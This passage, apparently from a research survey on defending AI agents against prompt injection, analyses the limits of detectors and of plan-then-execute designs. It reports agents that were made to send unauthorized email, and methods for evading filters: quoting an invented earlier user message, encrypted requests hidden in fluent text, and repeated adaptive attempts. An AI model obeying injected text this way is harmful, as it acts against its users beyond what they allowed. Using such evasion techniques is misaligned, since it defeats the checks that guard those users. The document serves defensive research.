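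On three open models, the better of the detector's two versions missed at most 3% of the conflicting instructions in tool outputs and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other outputs. Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100%, depending on the subject area. However, a rival classifier trained on the same data made no errors in four of the eight areas, even though it ignores how the instruction relates to the task, so much of the benchmark seems solvable from the wording alone. Jia and colleagues kept the user's request fixed and varied the tool output, whereas testing the context argument requires keeping the output fixed and varying the request.

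They also ran an adaptive attack with GCG. Missed attacks rose slightly, while the injections' success on the target model fell substantially. The search ran for only 50 steps, a tenth of the usual number, and did not try fluent rewriting. (The printed loss function would reward a higher detector score, the opposite of the stated aim, but the rise in misses suggests that the program used the right sign.)

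Even when a detector has access to the user's request, the request may not contain enough information. *AgentTracer* (2026) points out that users usually state only a high-level goal, not the steps needed to reach it. For example, a request to prepare for a meeting doesn't specify whether the agent may email the other participants. *AgentTracer* fills such gaps from a knowledge base of the operations a task normally needs.

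An instruction's source is also useful information, but a trusted label does not make every instruction legitimate. Chang and colleagues mention insiders, compromised accounts and mislabeled documents. Long-term memory adds another route, since an assistant can save a malicious rule from an untrusted document and treat it as trusted guidance in a later session.

The label also has to stay attached to the text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, study how well anyone could recover a text's origin from a model's internal representations alone. If trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

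(1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions of representations to 1 for distributions that never overlap. At 0.9, the best possible classifier still errs 5% of the time. This limit does not apply to a program that stores each text's source outside the model and enforces rules based on it.

### Situations that no policy can tell apart

Suppose a message from the gardening club says that the treasurer has approved a refund for seeds, and the user has told the assistant to pay approved refunds. In one case the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. If the assistant sees exactly the same information in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p*. Then

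P(pays the attacker) + P(refuses the real refund) = p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this for any action and any policy. The result covers fluent injections fully, because it does not depend on wording, computing power or training.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the two cases look identical. If the assistant can check the treasurer's approval in the club's records, the cases no longer look identical and the theorem does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this condition and do not claim that such a pair exists in every system. They argue that such pairs will become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each check verifies only some of the claims an attacker can invent.

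In their experiment, which had no such checks, an attacker model revised emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in up to three series of 15 attempts per scenario. The revised emails made the assistant send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common method was to quote an invented earlier message from the user. A mail program could check whether the user had sent that message, but the assistant had no tool for this and was instructed not to ask the user before sending.

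### Tramèr's reduction

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In this setting, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and has no reject option.

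In one example, an attacker alters a photograph of a cat by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, the new classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered photograph until it finds an image the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because the original photograph, which the detector accepts, lies within that distance. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and a robust detector correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of the original.

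This search is impractical on a large neural network, but the theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors, because researchers have long found robust classification difficult. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's reported accuracy was 75% at a given distance, while the best existing classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. These claims were so high mainly because most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks.

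The proof assumes that the attacker can alter the input only up to a set distance, that this distance obeys the triangle inequality, and that no alteration within it changes the correct label. A count of word edits obeys the inequality, so the theorem could apply to an attacker who replaces a few words. It does not directly cover free rewriting, which may change every word. The assumption about labels can also fail, since deleting the word "not" can turn a harmless sentence into an injection.

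### Hidden instructions and time-lock puzzles

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can recognize all harmful prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time unless one knows a secret. In the version they use, the solver repeatedly squares a number *r*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two primes.

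With *n* = 33 and *r* = 2, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. The exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long and the number of squarings is vast, only the person who made the puzzle can use this shortcut.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits, and the attacker uses them in place of the random bits a text generator would use to pick each word. The result reads like any other text from that generator. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this text from an innocent one.

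The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary a great deal, and that the filter has far less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues also prove versions for any polynomial-time filter, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish its own key. Another theorem covers filters on the model's output, for a specially constructed measure of harm.

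The filter cannot detect the hostile text by its fluency, since it is as fluent as innocent text. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the target, a model built to decode hidden messages, is contrived, but they argue that artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. But an ordinary assistant would find no instruction in the encoded text. The rewritten injections in this report's experiments state their instructions in readable words, so the theorem does not show that a filter must miss them.

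*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents another impossibility result, for defenses that apply a continuous transformation to prompts and leave safe ones unchanged. Its stated scope excludes systems whose classifiers can reject an input, as most injection detectors do.

### Base rates

Even a detector that is not subject to these limits can raise far more false alarms than real ones, as in the earlier email example, and the problem gets worse as attacks become rarer. If a company screens one million documents, 100 of them hostile, with a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign text, it will catch about 90 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

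| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 90 |
| Benign | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 168 hours to check them all. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change this, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign document in 11,000.

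How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. Blocking 9,999 legitimate documents may be unacceptable, but asking the user to confirm payments that rely on a flagged document may be only a small nuisance. The share of hostile documents can also be much higher for an organization under deliberate attack.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

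1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The chance passes 50% on the 14th attempt. To keep it below 5% over 50 attempts, the defender would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.1% per attempt.

The independence of attempts is a strong assumption. Sending the same text 50 times to a detector that always gives it the same score amounts to one attempt at evasion. Systems may also differ in how vulnerable they are. If half of them can never be fooled and the other half fail 10% of the time, the average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen system is only about 50%. By contrast, an attacker who improves the text after each failure has a rising chance of success.

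### Stacked detectors and unlike signals

An operator who runs two detectors and blocks whatever either one flags will miss only the attacks that both miss:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

The second factor equals B's ordinary miss rate only if the misses are independent. In the table, each detector is assumed to miss 10 of the 100 hostile documents.

| Attacks missed by A that B also misses | Missed by both |
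|---|---|
| 10%, independent misses | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 100%, identical misses | 10 |

The pair would also raise more false alarms, flagging about 19,900 benign documents instead of 9,999 if their errors were independent. Blocking only what both detectors flag would cut the false alarms to about 100 but catch only 81 attacks. Independence is doubtful for false alarms too, since over-defense makes different detectors react to the same attack-like vocabulary.

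Trained detectors probably miss many of the same attacks, since all three that Biswas tested gave low scores to the same harmless-sounding instructions inside documents. Adding a third such detector to the other two would presumably catch few additional attacks of this kind. The argument for combining different kinds of signals, such as wording, writing style and a model's activations, is that a single text then has to satisfy several different constraints to evade detection.

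Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. An attack that kept texts too short for this detector reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. A stack that also included pattern rules, a comparison with known attacks and a trained classifier caught all 20 of the same texts, and without the classifier it caught 14. But the attack targeted only the style detector, and with 20 texts the stack's true detection rate could be as low as 83%.

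In another of his tests, on 50 new business documents, the style detector found none of the 30 injections, while the stack without the trained classifier caught 22. The reported scores imply that the stack also flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, which is a high false-positive rate for ordinary use.

Activations offer a different kind of signal, and the suffix that evaded the probe of Wen and colleagues mostly failed to evade a text classifier. However, their evidence that the probe detects the model's actual decision is weaker for indirect injections. Replacing activations changed the outcome in 43.3% of those cases, but a random vector of the same size was just as effective. Wen and colleagues suspect that averaging over very different documents blurred the signal.

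### Limiting queries and hiding scores

Search and training programs need feedback, so an operator can slow them by limiting attempts and returning only a final answer. In the example above, a limit of ten attempts would reduce the attacker's chance from 92% to 40%. Munirathinam's software also stores each source's recent scores. In a test, after ten suspicious texts scored just below the threshold, it blocked a later text from the same source that would otherwise have passed.

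An attacker can get around such limits by using many accounts or practicing on a copy. AutoDojo's search also worked without scores. Attacks can carry over from one model to another. The emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's program built against Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded unchanged in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* uses a suitable test design, in which the attacker never sees the detector's score and revises texts based only on the target model's behavior. Measuring the value of secrecy itself would require running the same search with and without access to the scores, as the AutoDojo study did on a small scale. Nasr and colleagues would not count secrecy as real security if an attacker could overcome it with a day of extra computation on a GPU cluster.

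### Retraining on rewritten attacks

A detector trained on rewritten injections should catch close copies of them, which is useful because attackers reuse templates. But an attacker can then search for injections that evade the retrained detector. RPO, a defense that optimizes a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, is not a detector, but it also depends on resistance to known attacks extending to new ones. Nasr and colleagues defeated it 98% of the time with a reinforcement-learning attack and 96% with a gradient attack.

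Training data also has gaps. Chang and colleagues classified injections by nine properties, such as whether the text is visible to the user and whether the attack takes effect only under some condition. Across nine benchmarks, 13% of the possible category pairs never occurred.

When hostile and legitimate texts match, retraining a detector can only trade missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse, unless the detector also receives the context. Training the target model to resist injections does not necessarily avoid the problem. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained this way, sent more unauthorized replies than the original model, at rates of 88.2% with the false claim and 85.1% without it. When told to report suspicious emails, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of the injections and the original model flagged 89.8%.

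### Restricting what the agent may do

The remaining approach is to assume that some injections will get through and to limit their effects. An agent that refused to act at all would stop every attack, but as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out, it would also fail the user's task.

A clear rule can help even when it is only an instruction to the model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents 100 email threads that combined an authorized internal request with an unauthorized message to an outsider. Without an explicit rule, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. A rule that outside messages needed the user's approval reduced these rates to 12% and zero, respectively. A program that blocks such messages without approval would not depend on the model following the rule.

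Plan-then-execute designs apply such control to the whole task. The agent writes its list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, and a fixed program then runs only those calls. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the plan is to read the inbox, write the summary and show it to the user. If one of those messages contains an instruction to forward private emails, the program won't forward them because the plan has no step for it, however fluent the message is and whether or not a detector flags it.

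The plan fixes which actions are taken, but injected text can still change their content. The gardening club can still get its compliment to tulips into the summary, because the model that writes the summary has to read the message. Similarly, a bill can insert an attacker's account number into a payment the user requested. CaMeL, which stopped every injection in AutoDojo's tests, therefore also checks where each value came from.

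These designs cannot handle tasks where the agent must read something before it knows what to do, such as working through a to-do list, fixing a software fault by following clues in error messages, or negotiating with another person by email. The planner can prepare branches in advance, such as paying a refund only if the department head has approved it. But if the only evidence of approval is a sentence in an email, an attacker can write that sentence, and a system that ignores all such sentences will also ignore real approvals. The agent could instead stop after reading and ask the user to approve a new plan, but then the user has to recognize the injection.
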